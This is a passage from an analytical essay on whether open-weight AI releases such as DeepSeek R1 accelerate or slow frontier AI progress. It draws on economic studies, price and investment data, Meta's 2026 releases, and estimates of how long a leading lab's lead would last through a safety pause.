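Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. Each correct answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing power.

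During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model started writing longer answers and checking its own work without seeing any human examples of how to reason. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added example answers and further rounds of training to make R1.

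*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data and many of the training settings among the things DeepSeek didn't publish. The survey shows that this did little to hold other groups back. As a shortcut, some collected problems, used R1 to write out solutions, usually threw away the wrong ones, and fine-tuned an existing model on the rest. DeepSeek had made its own smaller models the same way. The table shows the results for models with 32 billion parameters, all of which started from versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

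| Project | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

Within about three months, two groups had matched DeepSeek's own small model on this test, one of them with a tenth as many examples. The scores aren't perfectly comparable because the projects started from slightly different versions of Qwen2.5, and of those in the table, only Light-R1 reported properly checking its training data for test questions.

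Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above. They ranged from TinyZero, which used a model of only 3 billion parameters, to large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi. Several also added to the public recipe by changing the algorithm or publishing new collections of problems.

This very rapid spread drew on several kinds of openness. The paper explained the method, and most groups started from Qwen2.5's public weights. R1 also showed users its reasoning, whereas o1 showed them only the final answer, as Amodei notes. The groups that took the shortcut needed that reasoning, but they could have obtained it through a website even if R1's weights had been secret.

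None of these reproductions beat the best closed models. R1 would have advanced the frontier only if a leading laboratory learned something from it, and there is little public evidence that one did. Amodei thought that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and many other companies had already found that reinforcement learning greatly improves models at mathematics and coding, so the main idea probably saved them little time. He considered DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, the real innovation. It handled memory more efficiently and pushed further with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. He expected American laboratories to apply any of these efficiency improvements they hadn't already found.

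But he also predicted that they would match DeepSeek's costs through their usual progress, without copying it. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, though he was also in a good position to know what at least one closed laboratory already had. He made this forecast in the week after R1's release, so it doesn't establish what anyone went on to use.

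The adoption of DeepSeek's methods is much better documented at Meta, which was then releasing the weights of its main models. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" in response to DeepSeek, two of them to work out how it had cut its costs and to use the same tactics for Llama. Zuckerberg also said publicly that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances. According to The Decoder, Meta had been debating mixture of experts for more than a year, and DeepSeek's results were reportedly a turning point in its decision to use the design in Llama 4.

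It isn't clear that this made Meta faster. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes reporting that Llama 4's troubles began when R1's success led Meta to reconsider Llama 4's architecture. So a company can learn of a better method and still lose time by switching to it halfway through a project. Meta also wasn't leading the field, so even a successful change would first have helped it catch up.

R1 had a wide influence on public research. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. Leading laboratories can read that research too, so R1 may have helped them indirectly. This could be its largest effect on the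 frontier, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a closed model uses an idea from a public paper.

### Pressure on rivals and new investment

A release can also make competitors hurry. On 28 January 2025, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that he might mean o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, the best public model improved sooner because OpenAI released one it had already finished, but the best model in existence stayed the same.

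Earlier releases could still speed up later work. A company might start training the next model sooner, or sooner earn the money to pay for it. It might also save time by testing less. Altman's post is evidence only that he wanted to change the release schedule, and he had an obvious reason to reassure customers and investors that week.

Sam Altman also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open language models since GPT-2. If DeepSeek prompted this, one open release led to another, which again spread existing abilities more than it extended them.

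Closed models can also put pressure on rivals. ChatGPT was closed, and it alarmed Google in 2022 as much as R1 alarmed Meta. A cheap, closed R1 might have worried American companies too. But R1's openness probably made the threat more credible, since anyone could test the weights, and more serious commercially, since anyone with the hardware could offer the model to customers.

Attention could also speed up AI by attracting investment. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant described a chain in which open models lead to more research, then more profitable products, then more investment, and finally earlier advanced AI. Another agreed that releases probably increase hype and investment, but thought the indirect effects were small overall and wasn't sure whether they were good or bad. The effect also depends on where the money goes. Money for start-ups that build on open models mostly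 pays for integration, while money for huge new training runs could advance the frontier.

R1 attracted attention, but investors first reacted by selling. US and European technology stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in one day, according to Fortune (2025), partly because investors wondered whether companies would still need so many chips. CNBC Africa reports that Meta stuck to its spending plans, but Meta had announced the week before the sell-off that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, so R1 can't have prompted that figure. Amodei's argument about compute multipliers gives a reason to expect more spending in the long run, because companies have more reason to spend if each dollar buys more intelligence. But he thought DeepSeek's costs were roughly on the existing trend, so by his account R1 shouldn't have changed anyone's plans very much.

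### Evidence from genes and mice

It is hard to know how AI would have developed without a particular release. But in biology, economists have found cases where some research materials became freely available and similar ones didn't, which allows a fairer comparison.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Celera restricted redistribution of its data and charged companies for commercial use. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, which it had done for all of them by 2003. Williams compared these genes with genes that had been public from the start. She counted later papers linking each gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

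Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. Celera's genes might simply have been less interesting, so Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but research on the affected genes still lagged years later.

*Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray and colleagues, studied research on genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled two important technologies for making such mice and imposed conditions on scientists who wanted to use them. In 1998 and 1999, it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made access much easier for academics. For the papers that first described the affected mice, the researchers compared how often other scientists cited them before and after the agreements.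 They did the same for papers about engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover, to account for changes that affected the whole field.

Follow-on research using the newly opened mice grew relative to research using other mice. Much of the growth came from scientists who hadn't worked with those mice before, and the research became more varied. The agreements also didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

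Not every restriction has such a large effect. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and found that gene patents had on average no clear effect on later research. A restriction's effect may depend on how hard it makes something to use in practice, and a patent doesn't hide a gene's sequence.

The genome and mouse studies support the idea that cheaper access brings in new people and produces more varied work, which fits what happened after Stable Diffusion and R1. This idea applies best to research done with a downloaded model, such as fine-tuning it for a new task or studying its internal workings, because the model is then an input to the research, as a mouse or a gene sequence is for a biologist.

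These percentages can't be applied to the speed of frontier AI progress. Both studies count follow-on work, and 25% more papers doesn't mean the most important discovery comes 25% sooner. A biology laboratory with a new mouse could also make a leading discovery on an ordinary budget, whereas most people with Kimi K3's weights lack the chips to train a better model. The companies that have the chips mostly have strong models of their own. A published training method is more like the mice, because it may give even a well-funded AI lab something it lacks.

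Williams's study also begins after Celera had sequenced the genes. It measures how others used the data, so it can't show whether Celera would have paid for the sequencing if it hadn't expected to sell access.

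## How openness can slow progress

A company that is considering a new frontier model has to make the same kind of decision as Celera. It pays for the training first and earns the money back later by selling access. If openness reduces what it expects to earn, it may train a smaller model, wait a year, or drop the project. The argument that openness slows progress has three steps:

1. Companies pay for frontier training because they expect to profit from it, and investors give them money for the same reason.
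2. Free substitutes push prices down. When a model's weights are public, any hosting company can offer it for little more than the cost of running it, so companies with closed models of similar quality can't charge much more.
3. Lower prices mean lower expected profits. Companies then invest less in the next model, and it arrives later.

The effect should be largest in an intense race, where each advance is very expensive and companies pursue it mainly for profit. Even Lambert accepts the argument in the extreme case. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 conversation, he said AI wouldn't be sustainable if everything were open.

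Bostrom traces the argument to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. One person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else, so once somebody has found a better way to train a model, the world gains most if the method is free. But Arrow pointed out in 1962 that inventors who can't stop others from using an idea collect little of its value, so companies will spend too little on research. Schumpeter had argued twenty years earlier that monopoly profits can pay for innovation, even though monopolies charge higher prices. Economists call this a trade-off between static efficiency (making the best use of what already exists) and dynamic efficiency (getting better things invented).

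The third step leaves out what a company would earn without a new model. The company's incentive to train one is the difference between its earnings with the new model and its earnings without it. Suppose a company would make $15 billion a year with its current model and $20 billion with a better one, so the better model is worth $5 billion a year. Then someone releases a free model as good as the current one. The company would now make only $2 billion with its current model, but perhaps $12 billion with the better one. It would earn much less than before in either case, but the better model is now worth $10 billion a year to it. Arrow made the related point in the same 1962 paper that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company with competitors, because a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

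Those numbers are invented, and the example assumes that free models take a while to match the new one. If a free equivalent appeared within a week, training the new model would earn the company almost nothing. Competition from open models can therefore raise spending when the lag is long and lower it when the lag is very short. The company also has to pay for the training, which is harder when its current profits have collapsed.

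### One open developer or a rule for everyone

Bostrom has doubts about a general rule for openness, such as a law or a professional norm, because of the incentive argument. But some incentives would remain under such a rule. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even when everything is public. Companies also do research so that their staff can understand and use other people's research. And an inventor may own something that the invention makes more valuable. For example, if a mining company invents a new way to extract ore, it can profit from using it on its own deposits even if other mining companies copy the method.

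A rule would also spare companies the cost of negotiating over patents. Together with the savings from less duplicated work, this could outweigh the lost investment in some cases.

Bostrom thinks one developer's decision to be open would plausibly speed up progress, because the others can still profit from their own inventions. The case is strongest for theory and better processes, and weaker for a product that competes directly with commercial ones. OpenAI could adopt a published training method, whereas an open-weight chatbot competes with what OpenAI sells. By this reasoning, publishing methods is more likely to speed up the next advance than publishing weights. Bostrom expects small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on speed in any case.

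### Free inventions that crowd out paid ones

In theory, even voluntarily giving inventions away can slow progress. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models an economy that grows by inventing new kinds of products. Companies sell the products they invent above cost, while philanthropists give their designs away, so those products sell at cost. One would expect the philanthropists to raise growth, because they add to the existing workforce without taking anyone away from other work, and their inventions make later inventions cheaper.

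In the short run they do. But people buy more of the free products because they are cheaper, and spend less on what the companies sell. The companies' profits fall, they invent less, and in the long run the economy can lose more paid inventions than it gains free ones. Without philanthropists, the growth rate in the model is

g = a(μ − 1) − r

where a is the productivity of researchers, μ is the price of a company's product divided by its cost, and r is the interest rate. In Saint-Paul's numerical example, a is 0.07, μ is about 1.43 and r is 0.02, which gives growth of 1% a year. With philanthropists equal to one-thousandth of the workforce, his equations give about 0.96%. He finds that free inventions always reduce long-run growth in the model if companies charge less than about 70% above cost. With higher markups, free inventions can raise it.

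The result depends on who makes the free inventions. Kiema (2005), in *Open Source Products as Nonproprietary Innovations in Endogenous Growth Theory*, found that it also holds in a model where new products replace old ones. But it reversed when research didn't need too much capital and people employed in research made the free inventions as a hobby, as many open-source programmers do. Frontier AI research, however, needs an enormous amount of capital, and models like Kimi K3 are not trained as a hobby.

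It also matters whether inventions build on one another. Saint-Paul's later paper, *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks* (2003), models N companies that each discover improvements at a rate λ. Each company advances at rate λ if they all keep their discoveries secret, but at rate λN if they share, because every discovery then moves all of them forward. A company that shares gives up its edge, but its competitors can then work on the next improvement, which it expects them to share in turn.

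Under some conditions, this is enough to make companies share without any law or threat of punishment. They may even spend more on research, because others will quickly improve on whatever they find. But each company has to expect the others to keep sharing. Otherwise, its best choice is to keep its own findings secret.

AI research is clearly cumulative. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses the transformer architecture, which earlier researchers developed. The later model fits AI better in this respect, but the earlier model fits better in others, because a free chatbot takes customers from paid ones.

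### Ten laboratories and five ideas

How far would research have to fall before sharing stopped being worthwhile? A small calculation, offered only as an illustration, gives a sense of the sizes. It adapts a model that Bostrom used in a footnote to explain why secrecy favours large teams. Suppose that ten laboratories are trying to build a more advanced system, which requires five separate ideas. Each laboratory finds any given idea at a rate of 0.1 a year, so its chance of finding that idea within five years is

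p = 1 − e^(−0.1 × 5) ≈ 39%

Its chance of finding all five is p⁵, or about 0.9%. If nobody shares anything, the chance that at least one of the ten laboratories has all five ideas is

1 − (1 − p⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 9%

If they share everything, they search as one group with a combined rate of 1 a year for each idea, and their chance of having all five is

(1 − e^(−5))⁵ ≈ 97%

Suppose sharing also reduces profits, so the laboratories do less research and find every idea more slowly. The last column of the table shows how much research would have to fall for sharing to be no faster than secrecy. The other columns show the chance of success after five years if research does not fall.

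| Ideas needed | Nothing shared | Everything shared | Fall in research that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 81.4% | 98.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 98.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 96.7% | 81% |

If an advance requires five ideas, sharing speeds up progress unless research falls by about 81%. If it requires only one, the first laboratory to find that idea has everything it needs, so sharing doesn't help and any fall in research slows progress.

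Real laboratories are somewhere between total secrecy and total openness. They publish some papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. Suppose the ten laboratories form two groups of five, with complete sharing inside each group. Their chance of finding all five ideas is then about 88%. Opening everything would still raise it to 97%, but a fall in research of only 27% would cancel the gain. So the more ideas already leak, the smaller the fall in investment needed for openness to slow progress.

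The calculation leaves out computing power. A laboratory that knows all five ideas may still need billions of dollars' worth of chips to use them. The calculation also treats the ideas as equally hard and assumes laboratories can find them in any order. Nobody could have invented R1's training method before there were good language models to train.

### A law to open every public model

*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes slowing AI with a law that would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, wrote to Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026, the same day Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development. Under the proposed law, Anthropic would have to publish the weights of Claude Fable on the day it released the model, and OpenAI would have to do the same with its models.

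Gold thinks ordinary safety rules would protect the leading companies instead of slowing them down. Those companies would help write the rules, since few others understand the technology well enough, and they could best afford the lawyers. He doesn't explain in detail how his own law would slow AI, but the incentive argument suggests that companies would have less money and less reason to train the next model, because they would find it hard to charge much for one that anyone can download.

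How much profits would fall depends on the licence. If Gold's law allowed terms like those in Kimi K3's licence, a developer could publish its weights and still collect money from the main hosting companies. A law that banned such terms would cut profits much more.

The law also exempts internal and research models. A company could therefore publish its best model and lose most of its pricing power, or keep the model private and lose the sales. Keeping it private would be attractive if the model were good enough to speed up the company's own research. The company could then keep advancing the frontier internally while the public used an older model. This is a fairly obvious way to dodge the law, although Gold writes that there is "nothing in it to game or dodge".

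Someone would still have to pay for the private model. Google and Meta can use advertising revenue, and governments can use taxes. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, told Lambert that sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars and could help finance open models.

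Lambert thinks national projects of this kind have not affected the frontier so far. His own employer, the Allen Institute, has a budget on the order of $100 million, far too little to compete with the leading companies. Gold's law might therefore slow AI for some time. It might also shift the lead from companies that make their money by selling models, such as Anthropic, to advertising companies and governments, which could decide to develop AI just as fast.

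Requiring developers to make their AI models fully open could even slow the adoption of existing AI. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a developer whose customer builds a product on its AI model and may later switch to a competitor's. The developer may charge a low fee at first, because a customer who gains experience with the AI model is more likely to stay. Compulsory full openness can make switching so easy that the developer gives up on keeping the customer and charges a high fee while it can. The customer then puts less work into its product, and in some cases this loss outweighs the benefits of openness. The analysis holds the quality of the AI constant, so it is about the adoption of existing AI and has no direct implications for frontier training.

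### Prices and revenue

Open models tend to be cheaper. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two papers from 2025 that put their prices 70% to 90% below those of equally capable closed models. The gap at the top was smaller when Mozilla compared list prices on 1 September 2026. The best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on a combined index of tests. An open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 cost 30% as much as Fable. Kimi K3's launch price showed that not every open model is cheap. DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output on 16 August, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price.

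Mozilla also reports that the cheapest GPT-4-level model costs about one-sixtieth of what one cost 45 months earlier. Open models probably contributed to that drop, but so did better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed companies.

These prices may put closed models above Saint-Paul's threshold of 70% above cost. If the hosts of open models charge roughly what it costs to run them, and closed models cost about the same to run, then a discount of 70% to 90% means that closed companies charge three to ten times their costs. At such markups, his model no longer implies that free inventions must slow growth. Both assumptions are shaky, though. For example, a closed model may be larger and more expensive to run than an open one with similar scores.

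It is less clear that open models have taken much money from closed ones. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same revenue figure from Mozilla's report but puts open models' share of use at 20%, measured by the amount of text that models process. If everyone who uses an open model had instead bought the same amount of use from closed companies at their average price, those companies' revenue would be 25% higher based on the 20% share and 50% higher based on Mozilla's estimate of a third.

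That overstates the lost sales, because many people use open models only because they are cheap. It also leaves out whatever closed companies lose by cutting their own prices to keep customers. Even so, most of the money goes to closed models. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* describes this as a puzzle, since open models routinely reach at least 90% of closed models' performance on common tests. Customers may be willing to pay a lot for the last 10%, or open models may be harder to set up and maintain. Either explanation would leave closed companies with profits to spend on training.

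### Investment after major open releases

Spending on frontier models rose after the releases of Llama in 2023 and R1 in 2025, which suggests that open releases had not badly damaged the incentive to invest. In April 2024, more than a year after the first Llama, Amodei said that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, that models costing about $1 billion were already in development, and that the cost could reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes these figures alongside an academic estimate that training costs had been growing 2.4-fold each year. The $5 billion to $10 billion figure was only a forecast, but companies don't plan for costs like that if they expect free models to take all their customers.

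DeepSeek's R1 was a stronger test of whether open models discourage investment, because it alarmed investors so much that Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day. But Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, about twice what it had planned for 2025. Most of that money pays for data centres, which also run existing models, so it isn't a direct measure of spending on frontier training. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 scared companies out of investing.

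Investment has risen, but companies might have spent even more without open competitors. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that each extra dollar of training was buying a smaller advantage over open models, which ought to weaken the case for spending at some point. Lambert was puzzled that the three leading American companies spent perhaps ten times as much as the Chinese laboratories and got only slightly better models. But he and Ball expected the gap to widen as the Americans' computing power, data and talent accumulated. If companies expect the same, they have a reason to keep spending.

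### What bond markets expected

Björkegren studies investors' expectations instead of companies' budgets. People who expect AI to make them very rich or to kill them have less reason to save for the future, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had tested this in 2025 and found, surprisingly, that the yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases. A bond's yield is roughly the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price. Nearly all the models in their sample were closed.

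Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. He summed the daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, and compared the sums with the general trend. Because some releases came close together, he estimated the effects of open and closed releases jointly. The table gives his results for 30-year bonds in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

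| 30-year US government bonds | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds | down 13 to 18 | up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | down 7 to 10 | up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

With all releases combined, the effect was close to zero. The models' test scores, their distance from the frontier and changes in forecasts of general AI didn't explain the difference between open and closed releases. Whether an open model's developer was Chinese also made little difference.

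One reading is that investors expect open models to bring more growth, or more danger, than closed ones. Another is that open models lead many ordinary companies to borrow to build their own AI systems, which pushes interest rates up. Either way, investors don't seem to expect open releases to reduce investment overall. But total investment could rise while spending on frontier research fell, because a bank that borrows to adapt an open model isn't funding that research.

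The evidence is also fragile. The study covers only 47 releases, and its results depend on the assumption that companies didn't time them around other financial news. The fall after closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise after open releases was often hard to distinguish from the trend.

Share prices should be a more direct test, because the incentive argument is about AI companies' profits. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, which fits the argument. With later releases included, Google's and Amazon's shares did slightly better around open ones, and many of the differences were small enough to be chance. The test also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares weren't publicly traded during the period and whose profits depend most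 directly on selling access to their models.

### Meta's closed and open models

Companies that release strong models for free often have a business reason known as "commoditize your complement". A complement is something people use together with a company's product, as they use petrol with cars. If the complement gets cheaper, demand for the product rises. Meta sells advertising in its apps, so it may gain from cheap AI that helps people and businesses make content for them, even if it earns nothing from the AI itself.

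Lambert doubts that this strategy works at the frontier. He points out that nobody has ever given away a complement that cost anything like a trillion dollars to make, and he thinks the strategy starts to fail as AI's costs approach that level. Meta's releases in 2026 are a good test of his view.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a family of models for laptops | open |
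| 12 October | Wonder and Wonder Full | closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | open |

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's expensive new research group, was available to outside developers only as a private preview for selected partners. That made it even more closed than competitors' paid models, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Meta's shares jumped 6% the day the model debuted, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Investors may have liked the closed strategy, or they may just have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model again.

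In August, Zuckerberg promised in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* to "resume releasing some open source models", but Meta has kept its frontier models closed. It made the Glimmer models by distilling the larger, closed Muse Spark. In October, it released the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, three days after announcing its frontier models, Wonder and Wonder Full. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta compared Wonder with the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and the open model with Chinese ones such as Kimi.

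So Meta still gives away strong models but keeps the newest ones for itself, which fits Lambert's view fairly well. Zuckerberg's essay also contains a reason for the split, since he writes that competitors copy innovations within months but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, a company loses a great deal by opening its best model on the first day, and much less if it waits until a better one is ready.

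Meta may have had other motives. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that openness could help Meta regain momentum after disappointing models and win political support against its closed rivals. A few months of releases from one company are not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

If other companies follow the same pattern, their open releases will mostly lower the price of slightly older abilities. No free model will match their newest models for a while, but a company that falls behind will lose that advantage. Open competition would then give companies a reason to train the next model sooner, as long as they can earn enough during their lead to pay for it.

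## Openness, the size of the lead and the possibility of a pause

A company that is ahead of its competitors can use its lead to make money, or it can pause to make its next model safer. Openness affects both options, and it could make slowing AI down much harder even if it didn't make advanced AI arrive sooner. Suppose that publishing methods and weights didn't change the average speed of progress at the frontier but brought every competitor closer to the leader. A leader that could once have paused for a year might now lose its lead within a month.

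### Six months of safety work

Bostrom made this argument in 2016 and considered it more important than any effect of openness on the speed of progress. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so he expected more of them to be close to the front when advanced AI arrives. If some safety work depends on the details of the finished system, it can't be done in advance, and a leader with close competitors has less time to pause and do it.

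His example is a method of control that takes six months to design, build and test. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead may be overtaken by a team that skips it. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the work, and the harder it is to get them all to wait. Safety measures that make a system perform worse cause the same problem. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead.

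Bostrom also saw an advantage in a close race, because it makes one small group less likely to end up controlling advanced AI. But he doubted that many rival AIs would keep one another in check, partly because laboratories that build on the same open code might all copy the same flaw.

Today a leading company's closest competitors are other closed companies. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So a company that stopped alone for Bostrom's six months would probably lose its lead even if nobody had published weights. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes the pressure inside a company, where every week of holding back gives a rival the chance to release something better and win over the company's customers, investors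 and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

Companies sometimes pause training briefly. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei called that delay "very substantial". It lasted at least six weeks, about a quarter of the time in Bostrom's example.

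Open models matter more if the leading American companies all stop together, whether by agreement or by law. The strongest remaining competitors would then be Chinese, and most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from this figure, and most other estimates are close to it. 80,000 Hours says that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models, rather than between countries, are similar or slightly shorter. Scott Alexander puts this gap at about six months in Astral Codex Ten, and Xataka's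 *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad*, a Spanish article on Amodei's plan, puts it at three to six months.

Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index puts it about five months behind, give or take two, which fits the shorter estimates.

All these estimates date a model from its public release, which probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush to release theirs. The article adds two months to the lead to account for this, a figure that is its author's guess.

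We can now compare Bostrom's six months with the lag. Suppose all the American companies stop for six months and the followers don't. The lead that remains is

L − 6s

where L is the lead in months before the pause, and s is the followers' speed during the pause as a share of the frontier's usual speed.

| Lead before the pause | Lead left if followers keep up the usual speed | Lead left if they go at half that speed |
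|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Kimi K3) | −1 month | 2 months |
| 7 months (Epoch's average) | 1 month | 4 months |
| 9 months (with unreleased models) | 3 months | 6 months |

So a joint pause of six months is probably just about feasible. But a leader may not want to risk the first row being correct, and a pause of a year would use up the lead in every row unless the followers slowed down too.

People disagree about whether the lag is growing. Mozilla's Krikorian wrote in July 2026 that the performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed sharply over the previous year. Four months later, danielms (2026) wrote in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the gap was probably widening, citing METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic had sped up. Both could be right, because Krikorian was writing about public models and danielms mainly about internal ones.

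The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If the frontier starts moving twice as fast and open models stay six months behind, they end up twice as far behind on any test that measures capability evenly. That would help a leader that wanted to pause, as long as the followers couldn't speed up in the same way. A follower still moving at the old speed would need a year to cover those six months of progress.

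### What keeps the followers close

The leading American companies publish neither their best weights nor most of their methods, yet Chinese models lag by only about half a year. ChinaTalk explains this with estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. By IFP's count, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with more computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves roughly the lag that Epoch measures.

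The evidence on distillation is thin. IFP relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with small models trained on R1's answers, which may be a poor guide to how much a large company gains by copying a competitor. But companies are clearly trying to copy competitors this way. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had harvested its models' answers in about 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on coding agents. In September Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

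Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers get by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk gives two reasons why the defences may not hold. First, researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on those reconstructions improved a great deal. Second, when a coding agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer has to be able to see what it does, so a competitor can record those actions and check whether the code works without seeing the reasoning.

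Followers save money in other ways too. Leading companies pay high prices for new datasets and environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark. Vendors often sell the same material to others months later for much less. Some methods leak through blog posts, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk calls all of this drafting, after cyclists who ride behind the leader to get out of the wind, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

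Anthropic similarly says that limited computing power holds the Chinese companies back, while loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation keep them close. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by dealing with both the loopholes and distillation. Anthropic would profit from weaker competitors, which is a reason not to rely on its word alone, but IFP's estimate of the lead without distillation falls within that range.

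If these estimates are roughly right, different kinds of openness would have very different effects on a leader's ability to pause. A leader that published its methods would lose part of its lead but keep the part that comes from having 16 times as many chips. Publishing the weights of its newest model would remove nearly all of the lead at once, because competitors would then have the model. Even a leader that publishes nothing gives followers something to copy if it sells access to its best model.

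This also means that followers may slow down when the leader does. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but can't make its models as good or better. If so, a follower could advance by copying during the first part of a pause, but would then have to advance by itself, with fewer chips. ChinaTalk makes the related point that if companies kept working but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the true lead might even grow.

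### Why followers open their models

In *Why Open Source?* (2026), Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel use game theory to ask when a laboratory in a race would choose to publish its model. Laboratory i ends up at the position

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

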